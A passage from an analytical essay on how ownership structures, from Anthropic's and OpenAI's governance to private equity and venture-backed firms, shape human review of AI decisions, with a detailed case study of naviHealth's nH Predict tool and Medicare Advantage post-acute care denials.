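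Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and their power has no end date. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They would influence human review only by choosing directors, who supervise the executives who set the reviewers' budgets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and regards it as serving good governance more than AI safety.

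The founders have a strong financial incentive as well as control. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the incentive but leave each with about $4 billion. However much they give away, they lose the controlling vote only if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

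Voting rights also can't remove a company's need for money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Revenue may cover much of the difference, but a company that expects to raise capital again has to care what investors think, even if they can't vote its managers out. Special shares don't protect it from competitors that check their products less and release them sooner, either.

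OpenAI's agreement with California bars the company's board from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, whereas Anthropic's directors have a general duty to balance those interests against others. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Unlike an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI also has an outside supervisor, the state attorney general. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a reduction in its right to appoint directors.

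The weak point in OpenAI's structure may be that nearly the same people sit on the boards of its Foundation and its company. Critics at *OpenAI Report Card* count only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also serve on the company's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026 and who also joined that committee. The other nine have to both protect the mission and run the business.

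The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so it gains from higher profits, unlike Anthropic's trust. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the stake and still control the board. Bracy objects to that separation of control from ownership, but a foundation with no shares would at least have less to gain from cutting costs. OpenAI may still come under pressure from public shareholders. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without deciding on the timing.

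Much would also depend on what counts as safety. Halting a dangerous model clearly does, but deciding how many employees check a model's decisions to close customers' accounts might count as ordinary business. On ordinary business, OpenAI's directors may weigh the cost to shareholders like any other board.

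## What data on AI adoption show about owners

Owners can cut human review of AI only at companies that use it, so differences in adoption between ownership types matter. Companies backed by venture capital seem to be furthest ahead, followed by those that private equity funds own. Faster adoption could leave more decisions unchecked even if all owners were equally careful. Suppose 59% of private equity-backed companies and 41% of others use AI, and one in ten AI-using companies in each group has only nominal review. Then 59 of every 1,000 private equity-backed companies would have nominal review, compared with 41 of every 1,000 others.

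### Technology spending after a fund invests

*Private Equity and Digital Transformation*, a May 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Srinivasan, Baik and Chen, measured technology adoption by IT spending and demand for workers with AI skills. Both were higher after private equity invested, including at companies outside the IT industry. The increase was larger when the investor had more experience with digital technology, and when the deal was growth equity, in which a fund pays for a company's expansion, usually with little borrowing.

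The growth equity result helps separate the effect of debt from that of a planned sale, because growth investors also intend to sell. If funds bought technology mainly to cut costs and meet interest payments, the increase should have been larger in buyouts, which carry more debt. Companies that spent more on technology after the investment also grew faster and innovated more. However, these are associations, and funds may choose companies that were already about to modernise.

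Neither measure shows what happened to human review. *Private Equity and Workers' Career Paths* (Agrawal and Tambe, 2016) found that workers at companies bought by private equity gained IT-related skills. Staff who understand the software better may be better at reviewing it.

### Subscriptions by type of owner

More recent figures come from Ramp, which sells a platform for managing company spending, and Accordion, a consultancy whose clients are mostly private equity funds and the companies they own. *Private equity-backed firms trail venture rivals on AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the two companies combined payments on Ramp's platform with a survey of 400 private equity investors and chief financial officers.

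| Owner | Companies that pay for AI tools |
|---|---|
| Venture capital | 77.4% |
| Private equity | 58.8% |
| Other | 40.8% |

Payment records are more reliable than managers' answers about whether they use AI, but they cover only Ramp's customers. They also miss AI bundled with other software, and a company counts as an adopter whether it bought one subscription for its finance director or a system that decides thousands of cases a day.

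Much of the gap in AI adoption between venture-backed and private equity-backed companies may have little to do with their owners. Among private equity-backed companies, 76% of those in technology, media and telecommunications paid for AI, compared with 39% in retail and consumer goods. At those rates, adoption would be 72% in a group with nine technology companies for every retailer and 57.5% in an evenly split group. The mix of industries alone would therefore produce a gap of about 15 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 18.6. Venture-backed companies are also younger, and older firms are generally less likely to use AI.

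That last finding comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, summarised in the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). It found that 69% of firms used AI across the four countries, and 78% in the United States. The Census Bureau's figure for US firms a few months later was about 20%. The wording of the questions and the mix of large and small firms probably explain most of the difference. But since two surveys of the same country differ by 58 points, the 18-point lead of private equity-backed companies over others on Ramp's platform shouldn't count for much until someone has compared similar firms.

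Listed companies are hard to place on the same scale, but industry matters a great deal among them too. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses annual reports, in which US law prohibits materially false statements, to separate real use from hype. By its measure, only 11% of these large companies had AI deeply integrated into their business in 2025, and two-thirds of those were technology companies. Another 10% used AI to produce goods or deliver services. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches listed companies' accounts with the dates on which they first bought OpenAI's enterprise product. Companies that had spent more per employee on sales and administration were more likely to adopt, but without technology companies and heavy spenders on research, the relationship was half as strong and could be due to chance.

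### Pressure from owners and the price at exit

Accordion and Ramp's survey shows that private equity investors are pressing for AI. Lagonsin reports that 98% of these investors had told chief financial officers to make it a priority, but fewer than a third of the officers had implemented it in a meaningful way. Nearly 68% of the officers didn't know where to begin or how to proceed. Consultants who sell help with this problem have an interest in finding it, though the finding may still be right.

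Accordion's *Private equity-backed firms trail venture rivals on AI* (2026) attributes private equity-backed companies' lag behind venture-backed ones partly to older systems and "more layers of governance". Some of those layers presumably involve people checking work, so an investor who sees them as an obstacle to AI might remove useful review along with unnecessary paperwork.

AI adoption is now rising quickly even in industries that have been slower to adopt it. The share of private equity-backed companies in health care and life sciences that pay for AI rose from 23% to 48% in a year. This can affect human review even if owners dismiss no one. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, about two-thirds of it through reduced hiring. If the prior-authorization contractor stopped hiring nurses while its requests grew, its nurses would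 have less time for each file.

A planned sale gives funds a further reason to buy AI. In a survey by the consultancy West Monroe (2019), 82% of respondents said mature digital investments raised a company's value at exit, and 75% said they sometimes made such investments to raise the sale price without expecting better performance before the sale. Investing for this reason fits Stein's theory, since a buyer can easily see a new AI system but not how long nurses spend checking it. It doesn't look like simple short-termism, though, because the fund pays now for benefits that the next owner will receive.

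AI adoption could have a large effect on a company's price. McKinsey's *Beyond productivity* reports that private equity-backed companies that adopt AI broadly have a median value, relative to revenue, about 2.3 times that of companies that use it opportunistically. Fast-growing software companies probably account for some of this difference, as they tend to use more AI and sell for more anyway. McKinsey also sells advice on AI and has invested in OpenAI's venture with buyout funds.

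Even a far smaller effect would matter to the contractor's owner. If the contractor earns $30 million, raising the exit multiple from ten to eleven adds $30 million to the price, three times what the fund gains by cutting checks from six minutes to two. The owner might therefore keep careful review to protect the software's reputation, or cut reviewers to show buyers how few people the software needs. The choice probably depends on how closely buyers look. *Private Equity's Future Is Digital First and AI Powered* (Hagenmüller, O'Niell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 100 senior private equity investors, in which nearly 30% said they already considered digital improvements while inspecting a company before buying it. Such an inspection could reveal that review is nominal, but an investor looking for possible savings may not be looking for hidden errors.

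### AI developers go into business with buyout funds

In May 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI set up companies with private equity funds to install AI at other businesses. The funds put in money and can introduce the new companies to hundreds of potential customers that the funds own.

Anthropic announced its venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs on 4 May. According to Blackstone (2026), the first customers would include companies the investors own and independent ones. OpenAI followed a week later with the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. OpenAI (2026) put the initial investment at more than $4 billion and said its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

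| | Anthropic's venture (now Ode) | OpenAI Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $1.5 billion | More than $4 billion invested, on top of a $10 billion valuation |
| Leading funds | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman | TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield |
| Control | A standalone company | OpenAI owns a majority |
| Guaranteed return | None announced | At least 17.5% a year for five years, with capped profits |
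| Work | Engineers build systems around Claude | Engineers build systems around OpenAI's models |

OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the guarantee. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported the 17.5% minimum return and the cap, and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) gave the five-year term. A 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. If the return compounds instead, the investors would be owed about $9 billion after five years.

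Such a guarantee resembles very expensive debt for whoever has to pay it. If DeployCo pays, it will need to sell a lot of AI quickly and may prefer customers who want fast savings. If OpenAI covers any shortfall, the pressure falls on OpenAI instead. The investors have less reason to hurry DeployCo, because they get their minimum either way. But the guarantee doesn't cover the companies the funds already own. Unlike its profit from DeployCo, a fund's profit from using DeployCo's software to raise earnings at those companies has no cap.

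*AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (2026), from the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, objects that these deals encourage companies to adopt tools in which their owners have invested. The group campaigns against the industry's practices, but the conflict of interest is real. A hospital chain that doubts a product might find it awkward to refuse it when its owner holds shares in the supplier. Capacity reports that DeployCo's private equity investors also get board seats, so some of the same firms may help direct both the seller and the buyer of a system. They could also use that influence to insist on careful review.

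### What the ventures have done since

Anthropic's venture bought Fractional AI, a firm that builds AI systems for businesses, in May and took the name Ode with Anthropic in July, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). Ode sends small teams of senior engineers into companies. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* that its chief executive, Chris Taylor, thinks it could one day be worth a trillion dollars. Ode's first acquisition after the launch was a consultancy, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*.

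Anthropic reportedly plans to repeat the arrangement in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, describes plans for a company with the private equity firm Hg, based in London and Berlin. *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic would invest its own money, Hg would invest money from its funds, and the company would serve businesses that Hg owns as well as others. It also quotes Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, as saying in October that Ode couldn't keep up with demand.

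How Ode charges may affect human review more than who owns it does. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that Ode wants payment for results. Suppose it took a fifth of the first year's savings at the contractor. Cutting checks from six minutes to two saves $1 million, so Ode would earn $200,000 and, like the owner, would gain from less review. If Ode were instead paid for decisions that survived an appeal, it would want the nurses to catch mistakes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem also applies here, with an outside supplier in place of the employee.

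DeployCo began with about 150 engineers from Tomoro, a consultancy that OpenAI agreed to buy. It then acquired a second firm, Northslope, and grew to several hundred engineers while still choosing its first customers, according to 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting. The article also says that an OpenAI engineer had earlier helped BBVA, a Spanish bank that has invested in DeployCo, rebuild a tool for analysing credit risk, partly by adding AI agents that check other agents' output. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

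Automated checking was worth adding at BBVA, and checks by software do not always reduce oversight. But at 80% accuracy, one answer in five is still wrong. Whether those errors reach a borrower depends on how the bank's analysts use the output. If they know that other agents have already checked it, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking) could make them less careful.

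Neither developer's announcement commits the new companies to any level of human review. OpenAI mentions connecting its models to customers' "controls" and lists governance among the things that matter in Tomoro's work. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of clinics where staff spend hours a day on documentation, prior authorizations and compliance reviews. Engineers would design tools with the clinicians, who would then have more time for patients. This could improve care, but it could also lead to AI writing a treatment request that AI at the insurer's contractor then refuses, with little human attention at either end.

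These are sales announcements, so the contracts may include such requirements even if the announcements don't mention them. Some investors do talk about oversight. Karen Sands, an executive at the fund manager Federated Hermes, told ION Analytics that firms gain an advantage by using AI in a controlled way with "human oversight", but she was discussing funds' own use of AI, where a mistake costs the fund money.

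### Venture investors who buy service firms

Venture capital has also moved closer to the buyout model. A startup normally sells software, and its customer decides how many people check the output. Some startups now use investors' money to buy service companies and automate the work themselves. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, has made this one of its strategies. It put $74 million into Titan, which develops AI tools for companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Titan bought one such company, RFA, in 2025.

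After a purchase like this, the startup is the deployer and employs the people who could check the AI. It combines venture capital's pressure to grow with a buyout owner's control over staffing. Suppose a service company has $20 million in revenue and $2 million in profit. Automation saves $4 million in wages and costs $1 million to run, so profit rises to $5 million. If the new owner spends $1 million on people to check the software, profit rises only to $4 million. That $1 million is a third of the gain from automation, and the owner could have put it towards buying the next company.

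There are also reasons to expect careful review. The engineers work for the same company as the technicians who know where the software goes wrong, so they may be able to fix errors more easily than an outside supplier could. RFA's customers are investment firms, which notice when their systems fail and can hire someone else. By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, Titan should have less to gain from reducing review than a company that processes insurance refusals.

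### The missing hours and override rates

Two contractors could look identical in all of these data because they buy the same AI system, spend the same amount on IT and advertise for the same engineers, even if one gives its nurses six minutes per file and the other gives them two. Surveys by consultancies are unlikely to record this difference, because their clients want to know how to adopt AI faster.

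Companies can measure human review when they want to. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the Anthropic team developing Claude Code, a programming tool, tracks how many people approve each change to its software, how many comments they make and how long the change waits for a person. Claude writes about 90% of the code. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, as long as this doesn't lead to more incidents or more reversed changes. An automated classifier determines whether zero, one or two people must approve each change.

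Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that less human reading per change needn't mean worse code. The effect on total harm is less certain, because if the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the number of reversed changes would have risen by a fifth. Anthropic sells the tool, so it has an interest in showing that this works.

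The method works because a programming team usually finds out when its software breaks. The contractor couldn't rely on its count of successful appeals in the same way, because some patients give up after a wrongful refusal.

Ode and DeployCo are unusually well placed to collect the missing data because they build systems inside many companies. Ode's customers include both businesses its investors own and independent ones. If Ode's engineers logged review time and override rates the same way at every customer, researchers could compare oversight under different owners among companies that use the same supplier. But the investors would have to let outsiders see the results, which might show that their own companies check AI output less.

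## One algorithm under four owners: naviHealth and Medicare Advantage

naviHealth is a real company that does much the same work as the invented prior-authorization contractor. American insurers hire it to decide how much care to pay for after a patient leaves hospital, and its staff use a forecasting tool called nH Predict. Two private equity firms and two listed companies have controlled naviHealth in turn, which ought to make it a good case for comparing owners. But nearly all the public evidence about its reviews dates from after the last private equity owner sold it.

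### Four owners

The private equity firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe backed naviHealth in its early years. Cardinal Health, a listed distributor of medicines, bought a controlling stake in 2015. In 2018 another private equity firm, Clayton, Dubilier & Rice (CD&R), paid $650 million for 55%, which implies a value of about $1.2 billion for the whole company. CD&R held its stake for only about two years before Optum, the health-services arm of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth Group also owns UnitedHealthcare, an insurer that had hired naviHealth in 2019.

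The table lists these sales alongside evidence from two sources. The first is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), an investigation by Democratic staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The second is *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which UnitedHealth Group's lawyers filed, with sworn statements, in a lawsuit about the tool.

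| Period | Controlling owner | What the two sources document |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2015 | Welsh Carson (private equity) | Nothing |
| 2015–2018 | Cardinal Health (listed) | The insurer Humana became a client in August 2017, under a contract that names an earlier version of the tool |
| 2018–2020 | CD&R (private equity) | One patient's forecast from June 2019; some work for UnitedHealthcare from July 2019 |
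| Since May 2020 | UnitedHealth Group (listed) | Internal minutes, presentations and emails, and a steep rise in refusals |

### Why a fixed payment rewards shorter stays

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and more than 30 million people were enrolled in it by 2023. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. The insurer generally keeps more money when it spends less on care.

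Insurers can save large sums on post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy, cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907. Sending one patient home instead saves roughly $12,700 at those prices, though insurers negotiate their own rates. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives higher averages for other facilities in 2023, with a stay costing $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term acute care hospital, which treats people who remain critically ill for weeks.

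At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, ten minutes of a nurse's time costs $10, which is almost nothing compared with these sums. The hypothetical contractor's owners gained by paying for fewer minutes of review, but a Medicare Advantage insurer gains far more by denying coverage than by shortening reviews. It might even pay for longer reviews if they turned up more reasons to deny coverage. The number of reviewers or the hours they work would then be a poor measure of how well patients were protected.

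Internal documents from CVS, the listed company that owns the insurer Aetna, show that managers made this comparison. They recorded savings on reviewers' time separately from savings on care, and estimated that refusing requests for stays in inpatient facilities had saved more than $660 million in 2018. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in 2022 CVS put aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

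A shorter stay isn't necessarily worse for the patient, because facilities can gain from keeping people too long. The nursing homes that private equity firms bought delayed discharges while Medicare was paying in full. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, the insurers' trade group responded to later criticism by citing a government estimate that traditional Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that wasn't reasonable and necessary. Some older studies also found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care and did as well as other patients, or better.

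### From a forecast to a refusal

nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients in skilled nursing facilities. According to a sworn statement by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, it estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy and help at home the patient will need, how far the patient's abilities will improve, and how likely a return to hospital is.

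A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose a date for reviewing the case. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or sends the case to a medical director, a physician. Only the medical director may end coverage. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for patients already in a facility, 460 clinicians who review requests for admission, and 122 medical directors.

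UnitedHealth Group maintains that nH Predict is a planning aid and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on it. Under those criteria, reviewers must judge whether the individual patient still needs daily skilled care, which can't be determined from an average for similar patients. Suppose the forecast is 16 days and the patient needs 24. If the coordinator reviews the case on day 16, reads the notes properly and approves eight more days, the forecast has done no harm, but it has influenced when somebody first asks whether care should stop.

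The targets managers set for coordinators may matter more than the software. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had told naviHealth staff to keep the length of patients' stays within 1% of nH Predict's forecast. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average over many patients, one patient could stay longer if another left early, but a coordinator who kept approving extra days would still miss the target.

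Coordinators' targets can increase refusals because coordinators decide which cases reach a physician. UnitedHealth argues that the targets are irrelevant to whether physicians relied on the tool, since coordinators can't refuse care themselves. But suppose a coordinator who used to refer 10 patients in 100 refers 30 to meet a target, and the physician, whose standards haven't changed, ends coverage for half of those referred. Refusals rise from five to 15, even though each one has a physician's name on it and the physician may have read every file conscientiously.

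Physicians also had the forecast available when they decided on admissions. Druga states that from 2019 until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a medical director. A physician could have ignored the forecast, but automation bias might arise in this kind of situation.

The number of physicians doesn't show whether their review was nominal, because the total number of cases per physician isn't public. UnitedHealthcare refused about 74,500 requests for post-acute care in 2022. Split among today's 122 medical directors, that would have been two or three refusals each per working day, which leaves plenty of time to read. But the directors also review cases that they then approve, decide when to end coverage for patients already in facilities, and work for other insurers.

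### What the Senate staff found

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so the figures that insurers publish would not have revealed the increase.

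nH Predict can't account for all of the increase in refusals. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth uses the tool only for skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare issued about 48,000 more post-acute refusals in 2022 than in 2020, calculated from the number of requests and the refusal rate for each type of facility. Of these additional refusals, 54% were for skilled nursing facilities. The other 46% were for rehabilitation facilities, where the refusal rate rose from 41.8% to 71.4%, and long-term acute care hospitals, where it rose from 50.9% to 83.7%.

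The change of owner doesn't fully explain the increase either. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, so its patients went through the same sale of the contractor in 2020. These are the shares of requests for skilled nursing facilities that each insurer refused:

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
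| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's rate rose by 11.2 percentage points while Humana's fell by 0.8. If UnitedHealth had made naviHealth stricter with all its clients, Humana's rate should have risen too. This suggests that what each insurer wanted, or how it used naviHealth, mattered more than who owned naviHealth. The comparison is rough because Humana suspended some authorization requirements during the pandemic, and it isn't clear what share of its requests naviHealth handled. UnitedHealthcare also gave naviHealth a much larger role from 2021, so for its patients the change of contractor nearly coincided with the change of owner.

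UnitedHealthcare was meanwhile automating other parts of its own reviews. In April 2021 a committee approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, software that points a nurse or doctor to the relevant evidence in a patient's file. In tests, it had cut six to ten minutes from each review. This could save time without weakening the review if those minutes had been spent searching through documents and the reviewer still had to verify the evidence. But the review would be worse if reviewers stopped noticing things the software hadn't highlighted.

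The same committee discussed a separate model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. In tests, reviews became faster and refusals rose. The minutes describe the rise as "validated", on the grounds that reviewers had found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The model may have helped catch mistaken approvals, but such evidence doesn't by itself show that a refusal was correct, because the rest of the file may still have supported the request. At the next meeting, committee members worried about the cost of more manual reviews, then tentatively approved the model.

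The Senate staff also concluded that Humana seemed to give contractors such as naviHealth more freedom to leave people out of decisions. The evidence for this is thin. In its policies, Humana called its own systems "augmented intelligence" and promised that clinicians would keep the final say, but it used the term "artificial intelligence" for outside suppliers. It said in the same passage that the guidelines covered those suppliers "where applicable". This wording may allow less human review, but it doesn't show that review was actually reduced.

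### What reversals on appeal can tell us

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published two reports on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled in June 2024. These insurers cover 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. They refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026).

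naviHealth handled half of all these requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7%, according to a July 2026 letter from two senators, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026).

It doesn't follow that 99.7% of UnitedHealthcare's refusals were wrong, and still less that nH Predict has an error rate of 99.7%. For every 1,000 requests to the 19 insurers, the numbers work out roughly like this:

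| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Approved at once | 880 |
| Refused, never appealed | 98 |
| Refused, appealed and reversed | 21 |
| Refused, appealed and upheld | 1 |

People appealed only 22 of the 120 refusals. About 17% of all refusals were wrong if every unappealed one was correct, and 95% were wrong if the unappealed ones were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true share could be almost anywhere between those figures. Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make the true share lower than 95%. But some very sick people have nobody to appeal for them, and others go home because they can't wait. These figures also don't cover mistakes among the 880 approvals.

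A reversal also doesn't prove that the reviewer misjudged the file, because the doctor may have sent missing records with the appeal. In January 2023 UnitedHealthcare staff discussed their high reversal rate and hoped to reduce it by collecting more information at the start. Insurers may also reverse refusals because any they uphold go to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower a plan's public quality rating.

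Even so, reversing nearly every appeal suggests a problem with the first review. If the reviewers lacked the records they needed, the patient still went without an approval that should have come at once. The insurer has little financial reason to fix this. At the earlier saving of $12,700 per patient, an insurer that lost every appeal would still save about $10,400 per refusal on average, because 82% of refusals are never appealed. This estimate leaves out later hospital visits and the cost of handling appeals, but those would have to average about $10,400 per refusal to cancel the saving.

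UnitedHealthcare's working group had also wondered whether machine learning could flag cases that patients were likely to appeal. Reviewing only those cases more carefully would lower the reversal rate without helping patients who wouldn't appeal, so a falling rate would be poor evidence that review had improved.

Reviewing a sample of all refusals, appealed or not, is a better method. HHS OIG (2022) reviewed a sample of refusals by 15 large insurers from one week in June 2019, and physicians examined the medical records in some of the cases. It concluded that 13% of the refused authorization requests had met Medicare's rules. The sample covered all kinds of care, so the figure shouldn't be applied to nursing facilities in 2024, but it is far below the reversal rates on appeal.

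The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, shows that insurers reversed a much smaller share of appealed refusals for the two more expensive types of facility than for nursing facilities: 43% for rehabilitation facilities and 36% for long-term hospitals. Insurers also refused far more of the requests for these two types. naviHealth refused 68% for rehabilitation facilities and 73% for long-term hospitals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A regulator who ranked the three types of care by reversals alone would conclude that nursing facilities had the worst problem, although patients were much more likely to be refused the other two.

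### What the Lokken lawsuit has established

In 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to end or refuse coverage, and they want to represent everyone who lost benefits in this way.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived are based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealthcare's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can decide whether that was true, but it won't decide whether the patients were entitled to more care, so even a complete victory for the families wouldn't establish how many refusals were medically wrong. If UnitedHealth wins because a physician made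 every decision, the ruling won't show whether the physicians had enough time or independence to disagree with the forecast.

The most useful ruling for the question of ownership concerns documents. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued on 9 March, UnitedHealth has to hand over:

- documents about buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, including any savings it expected
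- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017
- records of how the company's AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict
- policies and training for nursing-facility claims, back to January 2017

UnitedHealth had argued that nothing before July 2019 was relevant. Elkins disagreed because the families are entitled to find out whether practices changed once UnitedHealthcare began using the tool. She did not require the source code or the data behind the forecasts, so the families may learn what managers told staff to do with a forecast without learning how accurate the forecasts were. She also excluded policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where refusal rates were highest, because the families had no evidence that naviHealth used nH Predict there.

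The order says nothing about who is right. Elkins expressly left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

### Payment or ownership

The increase in refusals that the Senate staff documented happened under a listed owner with no planned sale. CVS, another listed company, refused a larger share of requests for nursing-facility care throughout the period, and in 2021 it introduced its own AI system to reduce spending on that care. Private equity ownership therefore isn't necessary for this behaviour. A fixed payment per member gives any profit-seeking insurer a strong reason to refuse expensive care, however long its owners plan to keep it.

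But insurers under the same payment system behave very differently. In June 2024 their refusal rates for skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. For-profit plans refused 13% of requests and non-profit plans 8%, according to LeadingAge. The plans may differ in their members and the hospitals they work with, so we can't attribute the whole gap to profit. Still, the gap fits the idea that a fixed payment does more damage when somebody can keep the savings.

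UnitedHealth's purchase may also have changed naviHealth's incentives in a way unrelated to time horizons. Under CD&R, naviHealth sold its services to insurers and had to keep them satisfied. After 2020, naviHealth still reviewed the requests, but it belonged to the same group as the insurer that saved money on each refusal. A private equity fund that owned both an insurer and its contractor would have the same incentive to refuse requests.

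This evidence does not show that review was careful in the private equity years. The Senate staff asked for data from 2019 to 2022, most of which postdates CD&R's sale of naviHealth. They describe only one patient record from CD&R's time. In that case, nH Predict forecast 16.6 days of care for someone who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. A single case proves little, since coverage may have ended then for good medical reasons, but it raises the possibility that UnitedHealth inherited the practice of ending coverage around the predicted date.

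### What the private equity years could reveal

The quickest way to find out which owner was responsible would be to check when managers set or tightened staff targets. If managers already expected coordinators to stay close to the forecast in 2017, the practice goes back at least to Cardinal. If the target appeared soon after CD&R invested, or became much tighter as the 2020 sale approached, that would be evidence of private equity influence. If it appeared only after May 2020, CD&R would look less responsible. The records that Elkins ordered should cover all three periods, although the public may see only what the parties later file in open court.

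naviHealth's contracts with insurers would show what CD&R stood to gain. A fixed fee per member gives the contractor no direct reward for a refusal, while a share of the savings does.

Researchers could use patient records to check whether behaviour changed as well as policy. Humana was a client from 2017, so they could follow its patients through both changes of owner and calculate how many stays ended within a day of the forecast. If, for example, the share rose from 20% under Cardinal to 35% under CD&R and stayed there under UnitedHealth, while the pattern of stays at similar insurers that didn't use naviHealth didn't change, that would point to CD&R's ownership as the cause. Physicians could then review a sample of refusals from each period, without knowing the dates, to see whether the proportion that were wrong also rose.

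The acquisition papers might matter most for the theory of short-term owners. In the earlier worked example, a buyer who discovered poor review lowered its offer. But UnitedHealth was buying a contractor that could reduce UnitedHealth's own spending on care, so it may have paid CD&R more for a tool that shortened stays. If the projected savings depended on refusing more care, the prospect of a sale would have given CD&R an incentive to keep review weak, even though UnitedHealth knew exactly what it was buying.

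## Five companies that reduced human checks

Court records may eventually show which of naviHealth's owners made its reviews stricter. The changes at five other companies, and the reasons managers gave for them, are already fairly clear. Venture investors backed Uber at the time, Twitter had just gone through a leveraged buyout, private equity firms owned RealPage and G/O Media, and Meta's founder controlled most of its votes. These cases became public because something went wrong or somebody leaked documents, so they are much better evidence of how companies weaken review than of how often they do it.

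### Uber: one operator instead of two

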